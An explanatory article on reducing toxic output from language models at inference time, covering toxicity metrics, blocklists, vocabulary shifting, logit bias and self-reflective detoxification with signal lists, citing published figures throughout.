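# Reducing toxic output from language models at inference time with signal lists and contrastive data

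## Toxic output and how it is measured

Language models learn to write by predicting text, mostly from the web, which contains a good deal of abuse. Models trained this way produce insults, slurs and demeaning claims about groups of people, sometimes after a harmless prompt. Researchers call such output toxic. In practice, they count a text as toxic if an automatic classifier rates it as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. This wording comes from Google Jigsaw's Perspective API, an online classifier that is the standard scorer in this research (Google is closing it at the end of 2026). Perspective returns a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the text is to be toxic, so a high score such as 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean the text is vicious.

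Detoxification means lowering a model's toxicity scores without making its writing worse. A developer can retrain the model or use an inference-time method, which leaves the model unchanged and alters how it generates text. Many inference-time methods use either a list of words that signal toxicity or the contrast between toxic and non-toxic examples.

### How a model picks the next token

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of them. It turns each token of the text so far into a row of numbers (an embedding) and passes these rows through a stack of layers. The intermediate results are the model's activations. At the end stands one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

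$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, which the user sets. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token.

Suppose the text so far is "The neighbours said he was", and the vocabulary has only three tokens: "quiet" with a logit of 2, "stupid" with 1 and "late" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 0.1, "quiet" has a probability above 99.99%, so it is almost always drawn. Many experiments also use nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, often 0.9, and draws from those. At a temperature of 1, "quiet" and "stupid" together reach 0.91, so "late" is removed but "stupid" can still be drawn.

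A method can intervene at several points to reduce toxic output. It can change the token scores. Subtracting 2 from the logit of "stupid" lowers its probability from 0.24 to 0.04, and setting the probability to zero leaves the other two words to share the whole. A method can also act earlier, by adding or removing a direction in the activations that is associated with toxic text, which changes the logits. Or it can leave the computation alone, check the text the model writes, and replace whatever fails the check. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) instead adjusts the embeddings of the prompt in small steps until the continuation's toxicity score is below 0.5. This method needs neither a word list nor toxic examples, but it has to call the toxicity classifier repeatedly for each prompt.

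### Word lists and contrastive data

The simplest word list is a blocklist, a fixed set of words that the model is forbidden to generate. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) set the probability of every word on a public list of profanity and slurs to zero, which had a modest effect on toxicity.

A signal list is a list of words that trigger a closer check of the text when they appear, but are not banned. The term comes from *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026), which introduces a procedure called Self-Reflective Detoxification (SRD). In SRD, a model flags toxic expressions in its own output, and the most frequent ones make up the list. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, a list of five contained "lazy", "stupid", "threat", "hate" and "terrible". Few people would want to ban these words outright, so the same model first checks the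 sentence and rewrites it only if it judges it toxic.

Contrastive data takes two forms. One is pairs of sentences, each made up of a toxic sentence and its non-toxic rewrite. The other is a set of toxic texts and a set of non-toxic texts, with no matching between them. Researchers use either form to tune an expert and an anti-expert (models whose difference in logits steers a third), to compute a steering vector (a direction in the activations), or to fine-tune the model itself.

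SRD mixes these uses, so it is easy to credit one with the results of another. Its signal list is used during generation, but the published figures on longer lists and larger data sets are for models that Zhang and colleagues later fine-tuned on pairs collected with the help of the list.

### RealToxicityPrompts and its measures

Comparing methods requires a common set of prompts, and most of this literature uses RealToxicityPrompts. Gehman and colleagues used Perspective to score sentences from a large corpus of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, because toxic sentences are rare online and a random sample would have contained few. They then used the first half of each of the 100,000 sentences as a prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic and about 77,000 are not. The prompts average just under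 12 tokens.

In the standard procedure a model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, of up to 20 tokens each, and Perspective scores them all. Two measures summarise the scores. Expected maximum toxicity (EMT) takes the worst continuation of each prompt and averages over prompts. With $s_{ij}$ as the score of continuation $j$ of prompt $i$, and $N$ prompts,

$$\text{EMT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j s_{ij}$$

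Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. The SRD experiments use a third measure, the toxic ratio, which is the share of all outputs that score above 0.5. An invented example with three prompts and four continuations each shows how far apart the three can lie:

| Prompt | Scores of the four continuations | Highest | At least one ≥ 0.5? | Number above 0.5 |
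|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.08, 0.62 | 0.62 | yes | 1 |
| B | 0.12, 0.20, 0.07, 0.31 | 0.31 | no | 0 |
| C | 0.55, 0.81, 0.30, 0.24 | 0.81 | yes | 2 |

The EMT is (0.62 + 0.31 + 0.81) / 3 = 0.58. The toxicity probability is 2/3, or 0.67. The toxic ratio is 3/12, or 0.25. Two papers may therefore report the same behaviour as "67% toxic" and "25% toxic" because they use different metrics.

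Zhang and colleagues add two measures of the extremes for SRD: the highest score in the whole test and the mean of the 50 highest. Both depend on the size of the test, since a larger set of outputs is more likely to contain a very toxic one. The highest score can also stay the same even when a method has made nearly all the other outputs less toxic.

The first results were bad. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had a toxicity probability of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts and 0.88 on toxic ones, with EMTs of 0.51 and 0.75. The much larger GPT-3 had similar toxicity probabilities of 0.50 and 0.87. Even CTRL, when set to write in the style of Wikipedia, had a toxicity probability of 0.44 on non-toxic prompts.

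The 0.48 is the probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries, so GPT-2's rate per output is much lower. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) repeated the test with one continuation per prompt, and about 4.2% of GPT-2's outputs on non-toxic prompts scored above 0.5. If every prompt carried the same risk, that rate would give a probability of 1 − 0.958²⁵, or about 0.66, over 25 tries. The measured 0.48 is lower, as expected if toxic continuations are concentrated on certain prompts, although the two figures are not exactly comparable because Perspective has changed since 2020.

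Toxicity scores depend on the sampling temperature as well as the number of continuations. Saglam and Kalogerias ran GPT-2 Large on 1,199 especially difficult prompts from the set. With 25 continuations at a temperature of 1, its EMT was 0.912 and its toxicity probability was 0.991. With three continuations at a temperature of 0.1, the same model, with no detoxification, scored 0.591 and 0.639 on the same prompts. A comparison of two methods is therefore meaningful only if both ran under the same sampling settings.

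None of these numbers registers whether the text is still any good. A model that answered every prompt with a row of full stops would presumably score very well. The usual safeguard is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, often a larger one than the model that wrote it:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\right)$$

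Here $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are the tokens of the text. If the evaluating model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text, but dull repetition also scores low, and the result depends on the evaluator. Saglam and Kalogerias found that Llama 3.1-8B had a lower perplexity than Alibaba's Qwen3-4B (3.54 against 4.28) when each was evaluated by a larger model from its own family. When Qwen3-14B evaluated both, Llama had the higher perplexity (4.46 against 4.09). Perplexity is therefore a poor way to rank different models, though it can show whether a method has damaged one model's text.

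### ToxiGen and hate without swearwords

RealToxicityPrompts contains plenty of open profanity, the easiest kind of toxicity to catch with a word list. To study toxicity that is harder to catch, researchers use *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022), a data set of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. Half of the statements are toxic and half are benign, and 98.2% contain no profanity or slurs. A typical toxic statement expresses a demeaning stereotype in calm language.

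Hartvigsen and colleagues used GPT-3 to write the statements. They first collected example sentences for each group, benign ones from blogs and news articles and toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit. They fed batches of examples to GPT-3, which tended to produce similar sentences, then picked the best results by hand and added them to the examples. For about 14,000 of the statements, they also used a toxicity classifier to steer GPT-3 towards hateful sentences that the classifier rated harmless and harmless sentences that it rated hateful. In a check on a challenging subset, human annotators labelled 94.5% of the toxic examples as hate speech.

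The purpose was to train and test classifiers. Detoxification researchers have since found another use for the data set, as a source of prompts. In SRD's "stress" test, Zhang and colleagues gave 4,000 ToxiGen prompts to four instruction-tuned models, that is, models with further training to follow requests and, in most cases, to avoid harmful output. The toxic ratios were:

| Model | Toxic ratio |
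|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 33.7% |

So instruction tuning had clearly not solved the problem in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. But these prompts invite toxicity. Some of Zhang and colleagues' published examples list two or three hateful statements about a group, and the obvious continuation is another. Ordinary users seldom write like that, so the percentages do not estimate how often they would see toxic text. The percentages also depend on the test set. In a separate comparison in the same work, the untreated Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct has a toxic ratio of 26.8% on one test set and 9.16% on prompts from ParaDetox, a collection of toxic sentences with polite rewrites.

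Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, got very different results from the same source. They tested five older chat models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama2-7B-Chat, on ToxiGen's hateful entries and found toxic responses in 0 to 1.5% of cases. Their models, classifier and selection of entries all differed from SRD's, so it is hard to say which difference contributed most to the gap. The task clearly matters too, because the range rose to 2.4–34.3% when they asked the models to summarise the entries instead of responding to them. A faithful summary of a hateful statement will tend to repeat the hate, and it is debatable whether that should count as a failure of the model.

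### Untreated models in 2026

Training after the initial pretraining makes a large difference. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on prompts drawn from an established trustworthiness benchmark. For Llama 3.1 8B the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 20.33% to 2.58%. On toxic prompts it fell from 98.75% to 62.79%, which is still most of them. (They describe the measure loosely, at one point as an average score, so the contrast between their models is safer than any comparison with other papers.)

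Newer base models also seem to be less toxic than GPT-2 before any intervention. On the 1,199 difficult prompts, with 25 continuations at a temperature of 1, Saglam and Kalogerias measured an EMT of 0.589 and a toxicity probability of 0.637 for Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.912 and 0.991 for GPT-2 Large.

Further training can reverse this progress. Developers now often train instruction-tuned models to reason step by step, and Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, measured the effect on toxicity using 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Under a neutral system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes the user's text), the instruction-tuned models had an average expected toxicity of 17.72%. Reasoning models made from such models by reinforcement learning averaged 31.37%, and those made by fine-tuning on written-out reasoning averaged 41.93%.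 Explicitly telling the fine-tuned group to avoid toxic content lowered its average only to 40.89%. These scores cover only the final answers, so they exclude any toxic passages in the reasoning.

There is much less evidence about the leading commercial systems. Kini and colleagues reviewed the developers' own reports on several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found evaluations of general safety but none of toxicity as a separate property. Most published measurements come from small open models, and applying their percentages to the systems most people use would be a guess.

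## Banning or down-weighting listed words

A blocklist acts after the model has computed its probabilities and before the software draws a token. The software sets the probability of every banned token to zero, then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they again add up to 1. For a set $B$ of banned tokens, the new probabilities are

$$p_i' = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i \in B \\[4pt] \dfrac{p_i}{1-\sum_{j \in B} p_j} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

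Programmers usually get the same result by setting the logit of a banned token to minus infinity before the softmax.

Take the unfinished sentence "My brother is such an", with four possible next tokens and a list that contains "idiot" but not "imbecile". The probabilities here are invented:

| Token | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| idiot | 0.40 | 0 |
| optimist | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| imbecile | 0.20 | 0.33 |
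| athlete | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The chance of an insult falls from 0.60 to 0.33, not 0.20, because "imbecile" gains part of the probability that "idiot" had.

Gehman and colleagues used LDNOOBW, a list that the stock-photo company Shutterstock published as *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012). Shutterstock compiled it to keep such words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. The company calls the choice of words subjective and gives its test for inclusion as "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" This test is reasonable for an image search, but it differs from judging whether a sentence is toxic.

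### Words made of several tokens

Many listed words are not single tokens. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a model may build from the tokens "cat" and "atonic". Banning "cat" would also block every other word that starts with that token.

Gehman and colleagues banned only the token that would complete a listed word. To block "catatonic", for example, the method leaves "cat" available and bans "atonic" whenever the text ends in "cat". The drawback is that the model then has to continue from "cat", possibly with a word that makes no sense there.

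Paech and colleagues built a sampler that backtracks. After a whole banned string has appeared, the sampler returns to the string's first token, lowers that token's probability at that one position and draws again. A first token such as "cat" therefore keeps its normal probability everywhere else, but the sampler must discard and regenerate text.

Spelling variants cause further gaps. OpenAI's *Using logit bias to define token probability* lists two token numbers for the word "time", one for the start of a text and one for after a space, so a ban has to cover both. Capital letters and plurals can add more entries. Models also pick up the disguised spellings people use online. In one output that Gehman and colleagues published, GPT-3 wrote a vulgar insult with dollar signs in place of two letters. Perspective still scored it 0.616, but a list of ordinary spellings would have missed it.

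A program can catch inflected forms by banning stems, the parts that related words share. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using the forbidden words on a card. Two open models played in Italian, and the program banned every token that began with a forbidden stem or was itself the beginning of one. One card listed the exclamation "per la miseria". The program took "per" ("for") and "la" ("the") as forbidden stems and banned 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and the start of unrelated words such as "permitting". It banned an average of 469 tokens per card, from a vocabulary of 262,145.

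### Vocabulary shifting

Vocabulary shifting replaces the yes-or-no ban with a score for every token in the vocabulary. If $z$ is the list of logits, the method computes

$$z' = z + \beta W t$$

$W$ holds two numbers for each token, one for its association with toxic text and one for non-toxic text. The vector $t$ selects one of the two, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the shift. Gehman and colleagues used $\beta = 3$.

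They learned $W$ from unmatched contrastive data consisting of about 152,000 of the least toxic web documents in their corpus and the same number of the most toxic. Each document had a toxicity label $t$. They froze GPT-2 and trained only $W$, so that the shifted logits predicted the documents better. A token that occurs in toxic documents more often than GPT-2 predicts gets a high toxic association. During generation, the software sets $t$ to "non-toxic", which raises the logits of tokens typical of the clean documents relative to those of other tokens.

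In the example above, suppose the non-toxic associations are −0.5 for "idiot", −0.4 for "imbecile" and +0.1 for both "optimist" and "athlete". With β = 3, the logits change by −1.5, −1.2 and +0.3, and the probabilities become 0.13 for "idiot", 0.09 for "imbecile", 0.59 for "optimist" and 0.20 for "athlete". The chance of an insult is now 0.22, lower than under the ban, because the shift also makes an unlisted insult less likely.

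However, the shift is the same in every context, so a token like "kill" gets the same penalty in a threat as in a sentence about killing weeds. Token scores learned from data also reflect only correlations. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) describes scores learned to improve answers to mathematical problems. Fragments such as "ime" and "reet" received negative scores because the words that contain them tended to occur in worse answers. The words "because" and "while", which are typical of rambling answers, also received negative scores. Scores learned from toxic text would presumably penalise some harmless fragments in the same way.

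### Results on GPT-2

Gehman and colleagues compared both methods with PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models), which Dathathri and colleagues introduced in 2020. PPLM uses a classifier instead of a word list. The classifier estimates how toxic the text is from the model's activations. PPLM then computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activations would lower that estimate fastest, and moves the activations slightly in that direction. In this experiment, PPLM took ten such steps before the model turned the altered activations into logits.

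The table gives EMT and toxicity probability for each method. The last row shows GPT-2 after further training on the non-toxic documents, so it is not an inference-time method.

| Method | EMT, toxic prompts | EMT, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Word filter | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
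| Vocabulary shifting | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| PPLM | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Further training | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.23 |

The word filter and vocabulary shifting both reduced toxicity only a little. With either method, about four in five toxic prompts still led to at least one toxic continuation. Vocabulary shifting did slightly better than the filter on non-toxic prompts, and it raised GPT-2's perplexity on ordinary web text only from 18.04 to 19.00. Further training on the clean documents reduced toxicity far more than vocabulary shifting did with documents from the same collections. Vocabulary shifting uses one number per token, which is evidently too little to capture most of the useful information in the documents.

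PPLM's lead is partly due to how the methods were tested. Gehman and colleagues sampled 10 continuations per prompt for PPLM and 25 for the other methods, and the worst of 10 tends to be less toxic than the worst of 25. They also let PPLM draw only from the ten most likely tokens and ran it on a larger GPT-2, though the size difference probably matters little, since the two sizes were about equally toxic when untreated.

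They cut the sample because PPLM needed about 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2. Generating 25 continuations for each of 100,000 prompts, one after another, would have taken 405 days with PPLM and six with plain GPT-2.

### Why so much toxicity remains

The measure partly explains this, because the worst of 25 outputs can stay toxic while the typical output improves. If a ban lowered the share of toxic outputs from 4% to 3% on every prompt, the probability of at least one toxic output in 25 would fall only from 0.64 to 0.53.

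Word bans fall short mainly because a text can be vile without containing a swearword, as nearly all of ToxiGen's hateful statements are. In one published example, GPT-2 with vocabulary shifting continues a sentence about "these idiots" with "time for both of them to be stabbed". That output scored 0.608, yet no sensible blocklist would contain "time", "both" or even "stabbed".

A token ban doesn't change the activations that made the banned word likely, and these tend to make its near-synonyms likely too. The Taboo experiment shows that models can convey a meaning without its usual words. Gemma-3-4B obeyed the rules of the game in 34.0% of its descriptions without any restriction, and in 98.5% when forbidden stems were banned. Human players guessed the target word from 38% of the descriptions that models wrote under token bans, compared with 23% when the models had only been told which words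 to avoid. The test was small, with eight annotators and 80 cards, and the aim of Taboo is to get round the forbidden words. Still, a hostile prompt may well have a similar effect, since it supplies the hostile meaning and leaves only the wording open.

*Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2024), however, reports a large benefit from adding a word ban to SASA, another inference-time method, on Llama-2. At SASA's weakest setting, the ban cut EMT from 0.829 to 0.517, a much larger drop than GPT-2's. At the strongest setting, it cut EMT from 0.426 to 0.178.

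The choice of prompts may explain the difference. This test used RealToxicityPrompts' "challenging" subset, 1,225 prompts that had led all five of the untreated models in the original study to write something highly toxic. Many of these prompts are toxic themselves, and some break off in the middle of a stock phrase, as in "full of", where a swearword is the obvious next token. Banning a list of swearwords can remove this kind of toxicity. Perspective also relies heavily on swearwords, so its scores make any method that deletes them look better than it is. Even so, much of the toxicity can remain. In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (2021), GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, had a toxicity rate of 44.5% on the same subset with 403 words banned.

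The ban also raised the perplexity of Llama-2's output, from 5.72 to 14.15 at the weakest setting and from 7.20 to 19.66 at the strongest. Some increase is unavoidable, because the evaluating model will assign a low probability to any substitute for an almost certain swearword. But a near-tripling suggests that the text often became awkward.

### Harmless text that lists block

Lists also block harmless text. LDNOOBW contains "sex", so a model under a strict ban can't write "sex education" or "sex chromosomes". Software that searches for listed strings inside longer words blocks even more, including the name of the English town of Scunthorpe. According to *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021), word lists wrongly flag pages that use the words in academic, rhetorical or expository contexts.

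Commercial products have had the same problem. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University (NYU), and his colleagues found a list of 1,170 blocked words in GitHub's programming assistant Copilot. The list included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist", according to NYU's *Banned*. Someone presumably added these words to keep the assistant out of political arguments, but they also appear in harmless code, such as a list of countries.

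The best measurements of over-blocking come from training data, where the same list is used to filter pages rather than model output. The makers of the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a collection of English web pages that Google used to train its T5 model, removed every page that contained even one word from LDNOOBW. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the corpus without this step and compared the two versions. The filter had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the rest, as expected, because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

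Dodge and colleagues then grouped a random sample of 100,000 removed pages by topic. Only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with science, medicine and health, or with law and politics.

They also estimated the dialect of each page with a statistical model built from tweets and US census data. The list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These estimates are based on wording and do not establish who wrote a page. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned racial or ethnic identities. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages mentioning "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual. Many pages in the sample were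 on subjects such as same-sex marriage.

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to build training sets from web pages. Their percentages do not apply to bans during generation, because a ban removes a single word from the model's options, whereas the C4 filter discarded a whole page. But both methods react to a word without regard to the sentence around it, a fault that SRD's signal list is designed to avoid.

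### Token bans in current interfaces

Anyone who runs an open model can edit its logits directly. For its hosted models, OpenAI offers a parameter called logit_bias, which lets developers add a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of any token they choose. In its API reference, OpenAI describes values between −1 and 1 as a mild adjustment and −100 as a ban. A bias of −1 multiplies a token's odds by 0.37, and −100 multiplies them by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The parameter may not work with every model, since support for parameters differs between models, particularly the newer reasoning models, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*.

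The makers of AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game, used the parameter with GPT-3 to let players ban words from their stories. In their post *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, they lowered the scores of the tokens for " Paris" and " par" and asked GPT-3 for the capital of France. It answered that France is a country. A ban can thus remove a correct answer as easily as an offensive one, and nothing in the output shows that anything is missing.

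Paech and colleagues tested how the length of the ban list affects output quality. Google's Gemma-3-12B wrote stories with 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 overused words and phrases suppressed, and GPT-5 graded the results. With a logit bias of −100, the researchers judged the output unusable at 2,000 patterns. At 8,000, the stories were repetitive, misspelt and incoherent, and scored 28 out of 100 for quality, compared with 68 for the untreated model. The likely cause is the "catatonic" problem repeated across thousands of entries, since each entry can block a common word beginning. LDNOOBW is much shorter, so a ban based on it should do less damage.

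Their backtracking sampler suppressed all 8,000 patterns with no loss of quality, but it reduced output per second by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000. They regard these as worst cases.

Paech and colleagues tested the sampler on clichés and leave toxic text to future work. Its "soft ban" would need care with toxic text. It multiplies the probability of a pattern's first token by $10^{-10s}$, where $s$ runs from 0 to 1. In their worked example, "tapestry" is on the list, but a user requests an essay on tapestry weaving. "Tapestry" has a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "Mural", has 0.0005. With $s = 0.2$, the probability of "Tapestry" drops to 0.0099, which is still about 20 times that of "Mural", so the sampler lets the word through because it has no reasonable alternative. This is sensible for a cliché, but with a list of slurs, the same rule would let one through whenever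 the prompt had made it the nearly certain next word, which is when a ban is most needed.

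## Signal lists that trigger a check and a rewrite

In SRD, a listed word only triggers a check, whereas a blocklist bans the word outright. When "stupid" appears, the model stops and checks whether the text it has written so far is toxic. If the text is about a stupid mistake in a crossword, the word stays. The words on the list therefore don't need to be chosen as carefully as those on a blocklist, since a harmless match only adds time. But a toxic sentence can still get through if it contains no listed word or if the model wrongly classifies it as harmless.

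### How a model builds its list

To collect the toxic expressions for each list, Zhang and colleagues had the model continue 8,000 prompts from ToxiGen and then mark its own continuations. They counted the words in the marked expressions and kept the most frequent. The researchers choose its length, and they tried 5, 10, 50 and 100 words. These are the lists of five:

| Model | Signal list |
|---|---|
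| Llama-3.1-8B | lazy, stupid, threat, hate, terrible |
| Llama-3.2-3B | hate, lazy, terrible, dumb, stupid |
| Llama-3-8B | threat, lazy, stupid, hate, not |
| Qwen2.5-7B | lazy, hate, stupid, not, violent |

"Lazy", "stupid" and "hate" appear on all four lists. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences between the lists to each model's habits and training data, but the overlap probably comes from the prompts. Like ToxiGen, the lists contain no swearwords. Prompts from a football forum would presumably produce quite different lists, so a developer might have to rebuild the list for each kind of text.

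"Not" appears in two of the lists because every word in a marked phrase counts. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote that a group "are not capable of being civilized", for example, all six words were counted. Many insults of this kind contain "not", which raises its count. By the same logic, "are" and "of" should also rank high, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain why neither appears in a five-word list.

The word "not" has some use as a signal. Hartvigsen and colleagues give an example of subtle hate, the claim that a group was "bred to be good at sports and entertainment, but not much else". The lists for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B would trigger a check at "not", while the other two would not trigger one anywhere in the sentence. However, "not" also triggers a check in harmless sentences such as "The library is not open on Sundays".

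### The generation loop

Once the list exists, the model generates text in a loop:

1. The model generates a word, and the software compares it with the list. If there is no match, the model goes on to the next word.
2. If there is a match, the software puts the text so far into a new prompt, which asks the same model whether it contains anything toxic, harmful or offensive. The model may answer only "Yes" or "No". After a "No", generation continues as before.
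3. After a "Yes", another prompt asks the model to rewrite the text respectfully and keep its core meaning.
4. The software stores the original and the rewrite as a pair, and the model continues from the rewrite.

The loop ends when the model finishes its text or reaches a length limit. The stored pairs later serve as data for fine-tuning.

Suppose Llama-3.1-8B, with its list of five, is writing about a new class at a school and generates "These students are lazy". Because "lazy" is on the list, the software stops and asks the model about the sentence, and the model answers "Yes". The rewriting prompt includes a longer version of this sentence as a demonstration, with the rewrite "These students may benefit from additional motivation and support to reach their full potential". If the model produces the same rewrite here, the software stores the pair and the model continues from there. If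 the text had been "My cats are lazy", the model would presumably have answered "No" and continued, whereas a blocklist would have prevented the word in both cases.

Zhang and colleagues' pseudocode compares single tokens with the list, so a listed word that the vocabulary splits into several tokens would need extra code, as it does with a blocklist. The pseudocode also accepts each rewrite without having the model check it again.

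### The cost of a triggered check

Let $c_g$ be the cost of generating one word, $c_c$ the cost of a check and $c_r$ the cost of a rewrite. If a share $m$ of the generated words match the list, and the model judges a share $t$ of the checked texts to be toxic, the expected cost per generated word is

$$C = c_g + m\,(c_c + t\,c_r)$$

The formula leaves out the comparison with the list, which takes almost no computation.

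A signal list makes self-checking practical by limiting checks to words that match the list. To take invented values, suppose generating a word takes 1 unit of compute, a check 5 and a rewrite 30. If 2% of words match and half of the checks lead to a rewrite, the average is 1 + 0.02 × (5 + 0.5 × 30) = 1.4 units per word. Checking after every word, with the same number of rewrites, would take 1 + 5 + 0.3 = 6.3 units per word.

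Now suppose that adding "not" to the list raises the match rate to 3% but finds no more toxic text. Only a third of the checks then lead to a rewrite, and compute rises to 1.45 units, so with these values a poorly chosen word adds little compute.

In practice, the amount of computation is less regular. In the pseudocode, both the check and the rewrite process everything the model has generated so far, so they take more computation as the text grows. A rewrite also discards words the model has already generated, so the computation per word of finished text is somewhat higher than $C$.

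### How well the models judge

SRD depends on models that can recognise toxic text when asked. Zhang and colleagues gave nine models 10,000 labelled texts from ToxiGen and asked for a 1 if a text was toxic and a 0 if it wasn't. They chose four models for SRD. The table also includes the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which they rejected.

| Model | Harmless texts called toxic | Toxic texts called harmless | AUC |
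|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.1% | 0% | 0.995 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 0% | 0.993 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.7% | 4.1% | 0.961 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 4.7% | 9.5% | 0.929 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 53.2% | 0% | 0.734 |

AUC usually measures how well a classifier ranks toxic texts above harmless ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. These models gave only a yes or a no, so their AUC is 1 minus the average of the two error rates. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, that is 1 − (0.047 + 0.095)/2 = 0.929. The base model missed no toxic text, but only by labeling more than half of the harmless texts toxic as well, so in the loop it would have rewritten many harmless sentences.

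The scores of the four chosen models look almost too good, and I think the test was easier than the work in the loop.

Some of the published test items contain two or three statements about a group, either all hateful or all harmless, whereas in the loop the model may have to judge only four words. On 10,000 tweets from ImplicitHate, a collection of real posts with veiled hate, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had an AUC of only 0.689. If Zhang and colleagues calculated this AUC in the same way, the model's two error rates averaged about 31%.

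The model also has to judge unfinished text. If "threat" is on the list, the check runs after "The idea that immigrants are a threat", before the model can add "has no support in the crime figures". If the model wrongly judges the text toxic at this point, the rewrite would remove an argument against prejudice.

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, measured how much harder unfinished text is to judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful responses, a broader category than toxic ones that includes instructions for crimes. On complete responses, it had a macro F1 of 92.75. (F1 combines the share of cases a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and macro F1 averages this over harmful and harmless responses.) When they ran it after every token, the score fell to 78.60. It still found 98% of the harmful responses, but it wrongly flagged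 37% of the harmless ones, up from 7%. SRD should raise fewer false alarms than this, because it checks only at listed words.

Li and colleagues' own solution uses no word list. They trained a monitor on 29,000 responses with a label for every word, so that it learned to judge unfinished text. The monitor scores each token as it appears and stops the output once the number of harmful tokens reaches a preset limit. A higher limit means fewer false alarms but more misses. The largest version had a macro F1 of 97.45, and on average the monitor needed to read only the first 18% of a response. In the cost formula, its match rate is 1, but each check takes little compute. Unlike SRD, it needs labelled training data, and it stops a harmful text without offering a replacement.

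### Toxic sentences without a listed word

Zhang and colleagues also tested the list separately from the judge. They split sentences generated by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct into those in which a new word matched the five-word list and those with no match, then scored both groups. Most matching sentences scored above 0.5, and most of the others scored below it. The researchers conclude that the list effectively separates toxic sentences from harmless ones.

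A match is evidently a good reason to check a sentence. But the published curves don't show how much toxic text has no match, because they give the distribution of scores within each group and not the groups' sizes. If 500 of 10,000 sentences matched, and 70% of these were toxic compared with 5% of the other 9,500, the curves would look much as Zhang and colleagues describe them. Yet 350 toxic sentences would be checked and 475 would not.

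Their other figures suggest that the real gap was larger. With the five-word list, the loop collected 514 pairs from 6,000 ToxiGen prompts. At the untreated model's toxic ratios of 26.8% and 33.7%, 6,000 prompts would produce roughly 1,600 to 2,000 toxic outputs. If the loop's prompts were about as provocative as the ones behind those ratios, it caught at most a third of the toxic outputs. Longer lists catch more, and Zhang and colleagues used a 50-word list in their main experiments.

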